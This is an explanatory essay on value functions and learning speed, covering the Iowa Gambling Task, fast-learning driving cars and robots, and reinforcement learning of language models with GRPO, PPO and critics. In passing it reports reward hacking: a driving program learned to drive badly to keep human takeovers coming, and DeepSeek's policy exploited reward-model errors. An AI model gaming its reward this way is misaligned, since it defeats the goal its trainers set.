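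The students also got faster at collecting goal images, averaging 422 milliseconds in the first set of blocks and 316 when the same images came back. Students whose collecting speed differed most between conditions also tended to show the largest differences in learning. This is a correlation, and the researchers point out that learning could be what speeds up collecting, because people who have learned the right key expect a success and are ready to collect it.

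Further experiments make simple repetition an unlikely explanation. Showing the same goals more often did not help by itself, and people did worse when an image was a goal on one attempt and not on another. When a few goals stayed the same throughout, people eventually learned from them about as efficiently as from points.

These experiments are the most direct evidence that people can acquire a reward function quickly. The images had no connection with food, pain or social approval, yet one label was enough to make students pursue them. That is hard to explain if every learned reward needs repeated pairing with one of Byrnes's inborn reactions. He could answer, though, that the students were really pursuing the approval that comes from doing a task well.

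A driving instructor's advice may work in the same way. A learner who is told to keep the car in the middle of the lane has a goal that they can check at every moment and that is simple enough to become automatic. Advice with many conditions, such as how much room to leave in different traffic and weather, would use up attention that a beginner needs for the pedals. However, the experiments were short, used tasks with a single correct key, and tested university students. They also supplied the goal, but someone learning without a teacher has to work out what to aim for, and a short rule that they invent may leave out something important.

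### The patient who could not decide

As evidence that part of the value function is inborn, Sutskever told Patel about a patient who lost his emotions after a stroke or an accident. The man still spoke well and passed tests, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever suggested that evolution may have hardcoded how emotions adjust people's value functions, and that people may need this to be effective in the world.

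He did not name the patient, but the story closely resembles that of "Elliot", whom the neurologist Antonio Damasio described in *Descartes' Error* (1994). Elliot was a successful businessman in his thirties when surgeons removed a brain tumour, along with damaged tissue from the lower middle part of his frontal lobes. His intelligence, memory and language remained good, but at work he might spend a whole afternoon deciding how to sort his documents. He lost his job, went into business with a disreputable partner and went bankrupt, and his marriage ended. He described all this calmly, as if it had happened to someone else, and told Damasio that subjects that had once moved him no longer did.

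Damasio's account is less extreme than Sutskever's. Elliot's emotions were very flat, but he still had rare, brief bursts of anger. Slowness was only part of his trouble, since he did make the decisions that ruined him. The damage also affected more than emotion, because the same brain region helps people compare options and change their minds when circumstances change. His case alone therefore cannot show that lost emotion caused his bad decisions.

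Another of Damasio's patients, with similar damage, drove to the laboratory on an icy day. The driver ahead of him braked in fright on a patch of ice and skidded off the road. The patient crossed the same patch calmly, following the rules he knew for driving on ice. Soon afterwards, he spent nearly half an hour weighing two dates for his next appointment. His lack of fear doesn't seem to have harmed his driving, and may have helped it. But he had learned to drive before his injury, so the story doesn't show whether a beginner could manage without fear.

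Damasio explains such cases with the somatic marker hypothesis. When something turns out badly, people have a bodily reaction, such as a racing heart or a tight stomach. Later, thinking about a similar choice revives part of that reaction, or the brain's record of it, and this steers them away before they have worked through the consequences. In reinforcement learning terms, a somatic marker is a learned value that people feel. Damasio thinks Elliot could still list his options and their likely results, but no option felt better or worse than the others.

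Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues tested the idea with a card game now called the Iowa Gambling Task. Players start with a loan of $2,000 in play money. They choose 100 cards, one at a time, from four decks without being told how the decks differ.

| Over ten cards | Gains | Losses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two risky decks | $1,000 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| Either of two safe decks | $500 | $250 | +$250 |

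Most healthy players try all four decks, like the risky ones at first, and then move to the safe ones. Patients with damage like Elliot's kept returning to the risky decks. In a 1997 study, the researchers also measured how much players sweated, a sign of arousal, and stopped the game regularly to ask what they had noticed. Before healthy players could say what was wrong with the risky decks, they had begun to avoid them and to sweat when about to choose from one. The patients never began to sweat before risky choices. Three of the six patients eventually worked out which decks were bad but still chose badly.

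If a bodily signal guided the healthy players before they understood the game, it would be a good example of the early sense of danger that Sutskever attributes to learner drivers. In 2004, Tiago Maia and James McClelland disputed that the players were guided this way. They thought the researchers' questions had been too vague to reveal what players knew, so they repeated the game with detailed questions about each deck. Players could usually identify the better decks by the time they began to favour them, and often earlier. When they chose well, they nearly always knew enough about the decks' results to account for their choices. Maia and McClelland concluded that an unconscious signal wasn't needed to explain how the players chose.

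Bechara, Damasio and colleagues replied in 2005 that their hypothesis doesn't require the signal to be unconscious. Emotion could help people act on what they know, and the patients who understood the game but played badly seemed to lack that help. This is a fair defence, but it means giving up the 1997 study's most striking claim, that people react physically to bad choices before they consciously know the choices are bad.

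A simpler explanation for the patients' losses is that their main difficulty may be in revising a value once it has formed. The risky decks pay well for the first several cards, so players have to abandon an early preference. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards in 2005 so that the losses showed up from the start, patients with this kind of damage played as well as healthy people. Patients with a disease that prevents most of these bodily reactions have also played the game normally, which suggests that the body itself is not essential. Damasio can answer, though, that the brain may simulate the reactions without the body's help.

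The case of Elliot therefore gives Sutskever only modest support. It fits the view that people need some way to value their options and that intelligence alone does not provide one, but it doesn't show that the values come from emotions or that evolution fixed them. It also concerns a man who had already learned what he needed to know.

In 1999, Steven Anderson and colleagues, including Damasio, described two adults who had suffered brain damage similar to Elliot's before they were 16 months old. Like Elliot, they made disastrous decisions and did not learn from the consequences. Unlike him, they also did badly on laboratory tests of social and moral reasoning. They seem never to have acquired the standards that Elliot learned before his operation and kept afterward. It is hard to be sure from only two cases, but the damaged region may matter more for learning what counts as doing well than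 for remembering it.

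## Machines that learn driving and handling skills from little experience

A machine also needs a standard of good performance. Several programs have learned part of driving in less time than a teenager needs, and robots have learned to use tools in under an hour. In each case people supplied the standard by taking over the controls, demonstrating the task or deciding in advance what would count as success, so the machine didn't have to work it out for itself. The robots also had a lot of earlier training. Machines can therefore learn quickly with known methods when a person, a demonstration or earlier training provides the standard.

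### A car that learned to keep to its lane in 15 minutes

In 2018 the British company Wayve put a small electric car on a 250-metre stretch of private road and let it learn to steer by trial and error. Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, describe this as the first time a deep reinforcement learning program had driven a real car. The car had a single camera and a speed limit of 10 kilometres an hour. Its network started with random values, so it began without any knowledge of roads. Each attempt went as follows:

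1. The policy chose a steering angle and a speed from the camera image, with some random variation so that it would try different things.
2. The car earned reward for its forward speed, so the total reward for an attempt depended on how far it got.
3. When the car left its lane and could not recover, a safety driver took over, which ended the attempt.
4. While the driver put the car back in the lane, the computer spent about 25 seconds updating the critic and the policy. It concentrated on the moments with the largest prediction errors.

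| Method | Training attempts | Training time | Distance per takeover in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random steering | none | none | 7 m |
| Driving straight ahead | none | none | 23 m |
| Learning from the camera image | 35 | 37 minutes | 143 m |
| Learning from a compressed image | 11 | 15 minutes | no takeover in 250 m |

These are the best results for each method. The quickest learner practised for less than 200 metres in total, so it must have handled some of the road without training on it.

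Fifteen minutes is far less than a teenager's 10 or 20 hours, but keeping to a lane is a small part of driving. The car had no destination, and the researchers discarded attempts in which another vehicle needed to use the road. They had also tuned the algorithm in a simulator beforehand.

The safety driver alone judged success, and the critic learned to predict how far the car would get before the driver took over. Kendall and colleagues recognised two weaknesses. A car rewarded for avoiding takeovers may avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as turning right across traffic in Britain. And as the car improves, takeovers become rare, so it has less to learn from. A year later, according to *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023), Wayve was driving in cities with a different method, a network trained to imitate expert human drivers.

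### A reward based on human stress

Wayve's car got its clearest signal only after it had left the lane, whereas a person would have felt uneasy sooner. In *Visceral Machines*, McDuff and Kapoor (2018) tried to give a machine something like this unease. When people are frightened, their bodies divert blood from the fingers to the muscles and vital organs, so the pulse in a fingertip weakens. Four experienced drivers each steered a simulated car through a maze for about 20 minutes while wearing a sensor on one finger. In one recording, the driver's pulse began to weaken before the car hit a wall.

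The researchers trained a network to predict the strength of the pulse from the driver's view of the maze. They then used its prediction, a number between 0 and 1, as part of the reward for a program learning to drive there:

reward = λ × task reward + (1 − λ) × predicted calm

The weight λ sets how much the task counts. Suppose that the task is to drive fast, and compare three situations, with invented numbers:

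| Situation | Task reward | Predicted calm | Total, λ = 1 | Total, λ = 0.25 | Total, λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, close to a wall | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Steady, in open space | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Standing still in open space | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

When rewarded only for the task, the program chooses to race along the wall until it crashes, and when rewarded only for calm, it chooses not to move. McDuff and Kapoor saw much the same in their experiments. Intermediate weights such as 0.25 gave the fastest learning, whether the task was to drive fast, to get far from the start or to reach a goal, but a program rewarded mostly for calm stayed safe by hardly moving. Another version, rewarded only for calm at first and then more for the task with each attempt, quickly learned not to crash.

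The researchers tested whether a handwritten rule would do as well by replacing the predicted pulse with a reward for keeping away from the nearest wall. The program did worse. They think the pulse also reflected other dangers, such as turning too fast in a tight space. The result gives Marblestone's view some support.

The network does roughly what Byrnes's predictors do, since it learns which sights come before a bodily reaction. But the four drivers had each held a licence for at least seven years, so they had already learned from experience what to fear on the road. The experiment shows that an expert's unease makes a useful reward, but leaves open how much unease a beginner would feel in situations that are actually dangerous.

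### How a takeover becomes a value

Wayve's car treated a takeover only as the end of an attempt, but a person who grabs the wheel also shows what the car should have done instead. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, use both pieces of information. Their program estimates Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s, and it receives no reward at all:

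1. The program drives while a person watches.
2. When the person dislikes what it is doing, they take over. The computer records the person's action and also the action that the program would have taken.
3. It trains the value of the person's action towards +1 and that of the overruled action towards −1.
4. For every recorded move, including those that nobody corrected, it also trains the value towards γ times the best value available in the next state.
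5. The program chooses the action with the highest value, and the process continues.

Suppose the program drives straight at a bend, the person steers left, and γ is 0.9. In the bend, steering left is now worth +1 and going straight −1. The move that brought the car to the bend gets a value of 0.9, and the move before that gets 0.81. Nobody commented on either move, but both led to the bend, where the program has now learned to steer left. In one simulator, the program reached its destination in 86 per cent of tests when values were spread back to earlier moves in this way, and in 22 per cent when they were not.

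Setting the values directly avoids two problems with using rewards. When Peng and colleagues instead gave the program a reward of +1 whenever the person was in control, since the person drives well, it learned to drive badly so that the person would keep taking over. They also could not subtract a reward for the overruled action, because the car never carried it out and nobody knows what would have followed. Unlike forecasts of reward in Sutton and Barto's sense, the resulting values measure how closely the program is doing what its teacher wants.

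The program that succeeded in 86 per cent of tests had practised for 40,000 steps, with a person in control for about 14,600 of them. A similar run took about an hour. The best ordinary reinforcement learning program took a million steps to reach 82 per cent and crashed about 2,760 times in training, while the program with a teacher crashed 77 times. In the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, 16 minutes of training were enough for a driving task. The method assumes an attentive teacher who always does the right thing, and clumsy teaching makes the program worse.

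Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Learning to Mastery*, took a version of this method onto the campus roads of Tianjin University. Their critic learns a range of possible values for each action instead of a single number. The car made ten decisions a second, so the stages of its training convert easily into time:

- For the first 17 minutes it drove erratically, and the person took over often.
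- After a little over an hour it could drive straight, but at an uneven speed.
- At about 83 minutes the researchers introduced harder scenes with pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles, and takeovers rose again for a while.
- After about two and a quarter hours it completed the route without help.

The full 100,000 decisions would take 2.8 hours, although the paper gives the training time as about two hours. The car then drove a second route, which included a busy junction and had not been used in training. The paper describes these drives but gives no failure rate.

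Of these experiments, this one most resembles a driving lesson, and the car learned about as fast as a person might. An instructor was ready to correct it throughout. Other equipment supplied its position in the lane, 240 measurements of the distance to nearby obstacles, and its next 30 checkpoints, so the car didn't have to interpret what it saw. A teenager gets the equivalent information from eyesight and years of practice at using it.

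A car that always needs a human instructor has not learned to judge its own driving. *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) notes that methods for training cars with human help rely heavily on human intervention, and it adds a second set of value estimates to assess how confident the policy should be.

### Sixty-three years of practice and half an hour of human driving

In simulated traffic, a program needs no safety driver and can crash any number of times without harm. In self-play, copies of one program control all the road users, so the traffic improves as the program does. But the copies can develop habits that work only with each other. For example, if the reward depends only on arriving safely, they may all learn to drive on the wrong side of the road.

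Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, corrected this with very little human driving. They first trained a network to imitate 30 minutes of recordings. A new program then learned by self-play, with a reward of +1 for reaching its destination and −1 for hitting something or leaving the road. During this practice, they penalised it for departing from what the imitating network would do:

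training loss = loss from reward + λ × departure from the imitating network

They tested the program in nine-second scenes among road users who followed recorded paths. The table gives the share of scenes in which the program caused a collision.

| Training | Human driving used | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | none | 2.1% |
| Self-play with the imitating network | 30 minutes | 0.7% |
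| Imitation alone | 30 minutes | 12.5% |
| Imitation alone | 52 days | 1.6% |

The half-hour of recordings also led the program to leave more room, give way at junctions and stop rushing to its destination. In a comparison that used slightly different versions of the programs, the share of collisions with an impact speed above 15 miles an hour fell from 23 to 2 per cent.

The program relied on two human judgements: the researchers decided that arriving is good and crashing is bad, and the recorded drivers showed which of the many safe ways to arrive other people would expect. It practised for 20 billion simulated steps, which amount to about 63 years, or 555,000 hours. That is nearly 28,000 times LeCun's figure of 20 hours for a teenager. The training took only 15 hours on one graphics card, which is little computing time for an engineer, but the program is still a very slow learner by Byrnes's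 way of counting.

It is also far from being a safe driver. A collision in 0.7 per cent of nine-second scenes would mean one about every 21 minutes. That probably exaggerates the danger, because the recorded road users cannot brake or swerve to avoid the program's car. But in the 200 hardest scenes, the rate was three or four times higher. Cornelisse and colleagues have not tested the program on a real road.

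How much self-play itself contributes is uncertain. *DriveZero* (2026) compared a program that controlled only its own car with versions that also controlled up to ten others, and found no consistent advantage for self-play, even with twice as many training updates. Cornelisse and colleagues found that the benefit of self-play depends on the test. Programs that had practised only among recorded road users did very well when tested with them, but were more likely to collide when a copy of the same program drove every car.

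### Robots that learn to use their hands

Who decides what counts as success is also a question for robots that handle objects. Three projects address it with different mixtures of correction, demonstration and earlier training. *ROVE* (2026), from the robotics division of the carmaker XPENG, describes a humanoid robot that wipes a whiteboard and puts bread into a toaster. In *HiFun*, Huang, Huai and colleagues (2026) trained robot hands to use tools such as a power drill and a pipette. In *HOST*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a two-armed robot that watches one video of a person doing an unfamiliar task and then attempts it.

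| Project | Earlier training | New experience | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ROVE* | A general robot model, and a critic trained on large collections of robot and human demonstrations | Three rounds of attempts and takeovers | From 45% to 80% (whiteboard) and from 57% to 87% (toaster) |
| Huang and colleagues | A finger skill practised on the real robot, and one demonstration expanded into 100 | 20 to 60 minutes of practice with corrections | 98.3% on average over six tasks |
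| Chen and colleagues | 193,462 robot recordings covering 229 tasks, and 5,847 videos of people | One video, ready to use after 29 seconds on average | 62% on average |

Taking over a humanoid robot is much harder than grabbing a steering wheel. The operator wears motion-capture equipment, has to match the robot's posture, and cannot feel what its fingers are touching. Even skilled operators hesitate or pull the hand back at first. A policy trained to imitate these takeovers also hesitated, and it succeeded less often than a policy trained only on the original demonstrations.

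The robot in *ROVE* therefore uses a critic to decide which recorded actions are worth copying. Each step costs 1 point and a failure costs 500, so a value of −100 means that the robot should finish in about 100 steps. Suppose that half of the recorded attempts from some position finish with a total of −100 and half with −500. The average is −300, but a robot that copies only the better attempts could do much better than that. The critic therefore gives more weight to outcomes above its estimate than to outcomes below it. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the estimate v settles where

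0.9 × (−100 − v) = 0.1 × (v + 500)

which gives v = −140. This optimism is reasonable if the bad outcomes came from clumsy handling. If they came from bad luck, the critic will expect too much.

The critic also had trouble recognising unfinished work. When it had trained without videos of people doing the task, it gave a half-erased whiteboard too high a value, probably because the robot had rarely experienced such states in its own attempts. After the researchers added such videos, which included people recovering from mistakes, its estimates followed the real progress more closely. The published comparison covers a single attempt, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

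Huang and colleagues divided the problem into two smaller ones. A person first guided the robot's fingers through a movement, such as pulling a drill's trigger, and the robot practised until it could perform the movement reliably. They then kept this skill unchanged and trained a second policy to move the arm and decide when to use the fingers. A person could correct the arm directly or start the finger movement by pressing a button.

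They first wanted a reward that penalised the robot for using its fingers too soon, but nearly every early attempt fails, so a single value function could have taught it never to use them. So they gave the critic two separate estimates, one for where the arm should go and one for when the fingers should act. Byrnes proposed the same kind of division for his songbird. A robot with the same correction buttons but a single policy for arm and fingers succeeded in only 13.7 per cent of trials.

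The critic also compares the value of each human correction with that of the action the robot would have taken, and the robot imitates a correction more strongly when the critic rates it higher. People still set the standard, because an operator marked the successes while the robot practised its finger skill, and a trained classifier detects when the whole task is complete. The hour of practice does not include the time spent on the finger skill.

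The robot built by Chen and colleagues judges its progress against someone else's performance in the video, which is a simple form of self-evaluation. It repeatedly estimates how far through the demonstrated task it is, predicts what its own cameras should see next, and works out a movement that would produce that view. Robots given only a written instruction succeeded about 17 per cent of the time. The best conventional method reached 56 per cent, but needed 50 demonstrations and more than four hours for each task.

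This is the closest any of these machines comes to learning a skill by watching, but it depends on extensive earlier training. The network's internal values stay fixed while it follows the video. This protects its old skills but prevents it from improving with practice, whereas a teenager who stalled the car on nearly four starts in ten would expect to do better the following week.

### Waymo and Tesla

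All these cars drove in simulators or on quiet roads, or had a person ready to take over. Waymo's taxis carry passengers through cities with nobody at the wheel. In a 2025 study, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, most of whom work for Waymo, examined the taxis' first 56.7 million miles. They estimated that the taxis had 85 per cent fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury than human drivers would have had in the same areas. Such crashes are rare, so the exact percentage is uncertain.

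Tesla's customers have supervised its driver-assistance system over billions of miles of driving. The company's safety figures for those miles therefore measure how safely a person and the system drive together, not how safely the system would drive alone.

Both companies train on large amounts of recorded driving and on simulated worlds. In February 2026, Waymo announced a simulator built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive scenes. The simulator can produce events the cars have hardly ever encountered, such as a tornado. Waymo also uses a program it calls a critic to find poor driving in its records, and then generates better alternatives for training. Tesla trains its network largely on its customers' driving, and can collect recordings of the moments when they take over from the software. So in deployed self-driving cars, too, the standard for good driving comes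 mostly from people, either as examples to copy or as rules about what counts as poor driving.

The mileage of these fleets is a poor measure of how much experience a machine needs to learn. Most of Waymo's miles come from carrying passengers with a system that could already drive. Many miles are also necessary just to show that a car is safe. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it was at least as safe as American drivers, who had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles:

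3.0 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million ≈ 275 million miles

Nobody asks a teenager for evidence of this kind. An examiner watches one short drive, and society accepts the higher crash rate that follows.

### Is the computer in the car too small?

A self-driving program has to be small enough to run quickly on an onboard computer. If the LessWrong essay's argument about size is right, a smaller program needs more data.

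The experiments with small networks only partly support this. The program trained by Cornelisse and colleagues has 650,000 parameters, far fewer than a language model, and needed only half an hour of human driving. It also needed 63 years of simulated practice. A larger network might have needed less, but nobody has made that comparison. Wayve's network was also small and learned its single task in minutes. Both tasks were much simpler than driving in a city from camera images, where a small network may still be a serious handicap.

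The limit also applies only to the finished program. A company can train a much larger network in a data centre, to get whatever benefit size brings, and then train a small one to imitate it, as Waymo says it does. The small network may need many examples, but the large one can supply them from simulated or recorded scenes without any more driving. Some of what the large network has learned will not fit into the small one, so memory probably limits how well the car can drive more than it affects how much real driving the company has to record. Memory would be a greater obstacle for the kind of machine Sutton wants, which would have to do all its learning on its onboard computer.

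## Why language models are often trained without a value function

Most of the cars and robots that learned quickly had a critic to forecast how an attempt would turn out, although people set the standard it learned. Developers of language models often leave the critic out. They let a model work through a whole problem, check the answer, and use the result to make everything the model wrote along the way more or less likely in future. The model gets no signal before the answer is checked, unlike Sutskever's teenager, who knows how the drive is going long before it ends. Models trained this way have still become very good at mathematics and programming.

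### One score for the whole attempt

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes this kind of training in detail. The developers took a language model that had already learned to predict text, and turned it into a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero by repeating four steps:

1. The model wrote 16 attempts at a problem, reasoning at length before giving an answer. Each attempt could run to 32,768 tokens, and later to twice that.
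2. A program scored every attempt. In mathematics it compared the final answer with the correct one, and in programming it ran the code on test cases.
3. The training software compared each score with the scores of the other attempts at the same problem.
4. It made every token of the better attempts more likely in future, and every token of the worse attempts less likely.

The model also earned some reward for formatting its answer as required, but its reasoning was not graded. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. DeepSeek had to leave out proof problems because it is hard to determine whether a proof is correct.

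Steps 3 and 4 use a method called group-relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It gives attempt i the credit

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model makes eight attempts and two are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct attempt gets (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets the same number, whether it is part of the key idea or an unnecessary detour.

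If all eight attempts fail, their scores all equal the mean and the model learns nothing from them. When the model solves a problem 1 per cent of the time, all eight attempts fail in 92 per cent of groups. The method therefore works best on problems that the model can already solve sometimes.

GRPO does estimate part of a value function. The group mean of 0.25 estimates the chance of success at the start of the problem, which is the value of the first state. But GRPO doesn't update that estimate as the attempt goes on.

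### How little a pass or fail tells the learner

Information theory can put a ceiling on what a learner finds out from one result. If the model succeeds with probability p, learning whether it passed or failed gives on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

A pass-or-fail result conveys at most 1 bit of information on average, when the success rate is 50 per cent. At a success rate of 1 per cent, the average is only about 0.08 bits, because the learner could nearly always have guessed the result. A success is then very informative, but it comes only about once in a hundred attempts.

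DeepSeek-R1, the more polished model that followed R1-Zero, used an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning on a set of competition problems from 2024. Training on an attempt of that length spreads at most 1 bit over nearly nine thousand tokens. When a model learns from ordinary text, by contrast, every token is a lesson. The Chinchilla example with 70 billion parameters had a loss of 1.974, which means that each new token carries about 2.8 bits that the model did not predict. (Most of those bits reflect choices by the writer that no model could have foreseen, so the useful part is much smaller.)

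Sutskever made the same point to Patel in terms of computing power. Long attempts take a lot of it to produce, and developers get "a relatively small amount of learning per rollout" (a rollout is one complete attempt).

So little information can still change a model's performance dramatically if the model already has most of what it needs. In DeepSeek's early experiments, the same kind of training did not meaningfully improve two smaller models' results on the AIME, and the models became repetitive as their answers got longer. It did improve another small model that already specialised in mathematics. Outcome rewards seem to work by drawing out and combining abilities from earlier training, much as a driving lesson builds on skills learned in childhood.

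### What a critic would add

A good critic would identify which parts of an attempt helped. In one of the six failed attempts, the model might find a clever substitution, then lose a minus sign and write down a wrong answer. The value of each state is the probability that the model will get the right answer from there.

| Step | Value before | Value after | Critic, λ = 0 | Critic, λ = 0.5 | Critic, λ = 1 | GRPO |
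|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the substitution | 0.25 | 0.80 | +0.55 | +0.18 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| Loses the minus sign | 0.80 | 0.10 | −0.70 | −0.75 | −0.80 | −0.58 |
| Writes the wrong answer | 0.10 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.58 |

GRPO discourages the good substitution as strongly as the lost sign. The column for λ = 0 contains the ordinary prediction errors, which reward the substitution and assign most of the penalty to the lost sign.

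The other two columns come from proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard method with a critic, which also limits how far each update can change the policy. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) points out that GRPO differs from PPO only in how it works out the credit for each token. PPO usually relies on a formula called generalized advantage estimation:

Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …, where δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

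Here δₜ is the prediction error at step t, and γ is 1 in the example. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later errors count toward a step's credit. The learner relies entirely on the critic when λ is 0. If λ is 1, the later forecasts cancel out, and the credit is the final reward minus the value before the step. A later slip then lowers the credit for the substitution, and this distortion averages out only over many attempts.

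A low λ gives precise credit if the critic is accurate and misleading credit if it isn't, while a high λ relies less on the critic but is noisier. Most of the debate over critics in language models is about whether they are accurate enough to justify a low λ.

### Why DeepSeek left the critic out

DeepSeek's first reason for leaving out the value function was the memory and computation it requires. The value function, or critic, is usually another language model of about the same size, which also has to be held in memory and trained. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) puts the extra memory for a 7-billion-parameter model at 112 gigabytes.

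The second reason is that a critic has to predict the final result from a partial answer, which is hard when a model reasons at length, because it often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier. In the example above, the lost minus sign leads to a wrong answer if the model never checks its work, but only to a brief delay if it does.

PPO was also sensitive to λ. In a comparison on mathematics problems, *DeepSeek-R1* reports that PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with λ at the usual 0.95, but nearly as well with λ at 1. The formula suggests why. With λ at 0.95, a token 200 places before the end receives 0.95²⁰⁰, or less than 0.01 per cent, of the surprise at the final result. The training signal for early tokens then comes almost entirely from the critic's forecasts, so errors in those forecasts can push the model in the wrong direction. Setting λ to 1 avoided this problem, but DeepSeek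 still had to train a second large model, with no gain in accuracy.

DeepSeek also tried rewarding each step of the reasoning, using a model to assess whether the step was correct, but gave up for three reasons. General reasoning doesn't divide neatly into steps. It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is right, since automatic labels may be poor and people cannot label enough steps. And the policy learned to exploit errors in the reward model, which DeepSeek considers inevitable with such models.

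Step rewards, which are easily confused with a value function, change the goal of training. A model that earns reward for correct-looking steps can do well by writing many of them. A value function only predicts the reward for the final answer, so the goal stays the same. A bad value function adds only noise when λ is 1, but it can push the policy in the wrong direction when λ is lower.

DeepSeek also tried tree search, the approach that worked for AlphaZero, in which a program explores many continuations and uses a value function to choose among them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reviews the project's history, reports that DeepSeek abandoned it partly because a sufficiently fine-grained value model was hard to train. Without one, the language model couldn't keep improving through its own searches. DeepSeek says its failures don't prove that these approaches can't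 work.

### How bad the critics were

Kazemnejad and colleagues had already measured how accurately a PPO critic estimates the value of partial solutions. They used a 7-billion-parameter model that was being trained on competition mathematics, and had it complete the solution 256 times from the end of each reasoning step. The share of correct answers gave a nearly exact value for each step, which they compared with the critic's estimate.

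In one test, researchers gave the critic five possible next steps and checked whether it gave the highest value to the best one. Guessing would succeed a fifth of the time, and for most of the training the critic did little better. Yet its forecasts explained 70 to 90 per cent of the variation in results, a good score on the standard measure of a critic's quality. Presumably it had learned to tell easy problems from hard ones, which accounts for much of that variation, but not good steps from bad ones.

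The critic's errors also grew as the reasoning went on. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that it had memorised the early steps, which are similar across attempts, and failed to generalise to the later ones, which vary more.

Their own method, VinePPO, replaces the critic with repeated attempts. From each step, the model finishes the solution nine times, and VinePPO uses the share of correct answers as the value. If the true chance of success is 50 per cent, nine attempts give an estimate that is typically off by about 17 percentage points, but the errors average out to zero. In their experiments, VinePPO was more accurate than both PPO and GRPO. Each round of training took up to five times as long as with PPO, but VinePPO needed so many fewer rounds that it reached PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time with a small model and two-thirds of the time with a larger one.

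The experiment shows that better credit assignment can speed up learning in language models, and that the learned critics were the weak point. But it depends on being able to return to any point in a solution, which a program can do with text by feeding the same words back in. A driver can't go back nine times to the moment before a skid, except in imagination.

### Repairing the critic

Other researchers kept the critic and tried to improve it. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, made seven changes to PPO and reported the best results to date on the 2024 AIME for a model with 32 billion parameters, ahead of GRPO and a related method. One change adjusts λ to the length of the answer:

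λ = 1 − 1 ÷ (α × length)

This stops the influence of the final result from fading in long answers. With α at 0.5, even the first token gets about 14 per cent of its credit from the actual result, however long the answer is. With α at 1.5, it gets about 51 per cent.

VAPO showed that critics can work in long reasoning, but its success does not show how much the critic contributed. *Start Classifying* (2026) lists the refinements that later systems took from VAPO, and several, such as a different limit on policy updates, are unrelated to estimating value. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO* (2025) also questions, on theoretical grounds, how accurate VAPO's critic can be and how well it would generalize.

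Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, think that ordinary critics fail because they answer too quickly. A standard critic reads a partial solution and produces a number in a single pass through the network, which allows only a fixed amount of computation. To know whether a half-finished proof will succeed, it may be necessary to work through some of what remains. Results in complexity theory suggest that some value functions are beyond any network that answers in one pass. (They do not show that ordinary mathematics problems are among them.)

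If this is right, making the critic larger should hardly help. Shan and colleagues trained ordinary critics with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, ten times at each size, and found nearly the same error at every size. They then built a critic that writes out its reasoning about the partial solution before giving a score from 0 to 10. Its errors were smaller than the ordinary critic's at every size, and they shrank as the critic grew.

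They trained this critic with a reward of

1 − (result − forecast)²

where the result is 1 or 0. Suppose that the critic gives a partial solution a score of 7, or 0.7. It earns 0.91 if the solution succeeds and 0.51 if it fails. If seven in ten such solutions really do succeed, no other forecast would earn more on average, so the rule teaches the critic to be neither overconfident nor too cautious.

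The researchers also asked both kinds of critic to pick the best continuation from several:

| Possible continuations | Guessing | Ordinary critic | Critic that reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 71% |
| 4 | 25% | 39% | 49% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20% | 33% |

The new critic was also more accurate on unfamiliar material. Both critics had trained only on mathematics. The new critic's squared error was 20 per cent lower than the ordinary critic's on problems similar to the training problems, and 49 per cent lower on science questions. Writing out the reasoning apparently helped it judge solutions by features that carry over from one subject to another.

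The policy improved much less than the critic did. After training with the reasoning critic, a model with 8 billion parameters averaged 51.9 per cent on six mathematics tests, compared with 50.4 with an ordinary critic and 50.2 with GRPO. Nearly all of the gain came from two of the tests, and on two others a method without a critic did slightly better. Each round of training used about 2.1 times as many resources as ordinary PPO. Shan and colleagues argue that faster learning makes up for this. The lead was still growing when training ended.

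### Can a model judge its own progress?

Patel suggested to Sutskever that developers who use one language model to grade another might already have a kind of value function. Shan and colleagues tested something close to this by having GPT-5, a far stronger model than the one they were training, estimate the chance that the weaker model would finish a solution correctly. GPT-5's estimates were typically off by about 40 percentage points, or 36 when the researchers gave it the weaker model's size and average success rate. Their own critic, trained on actual results, was typically off by 23 points.

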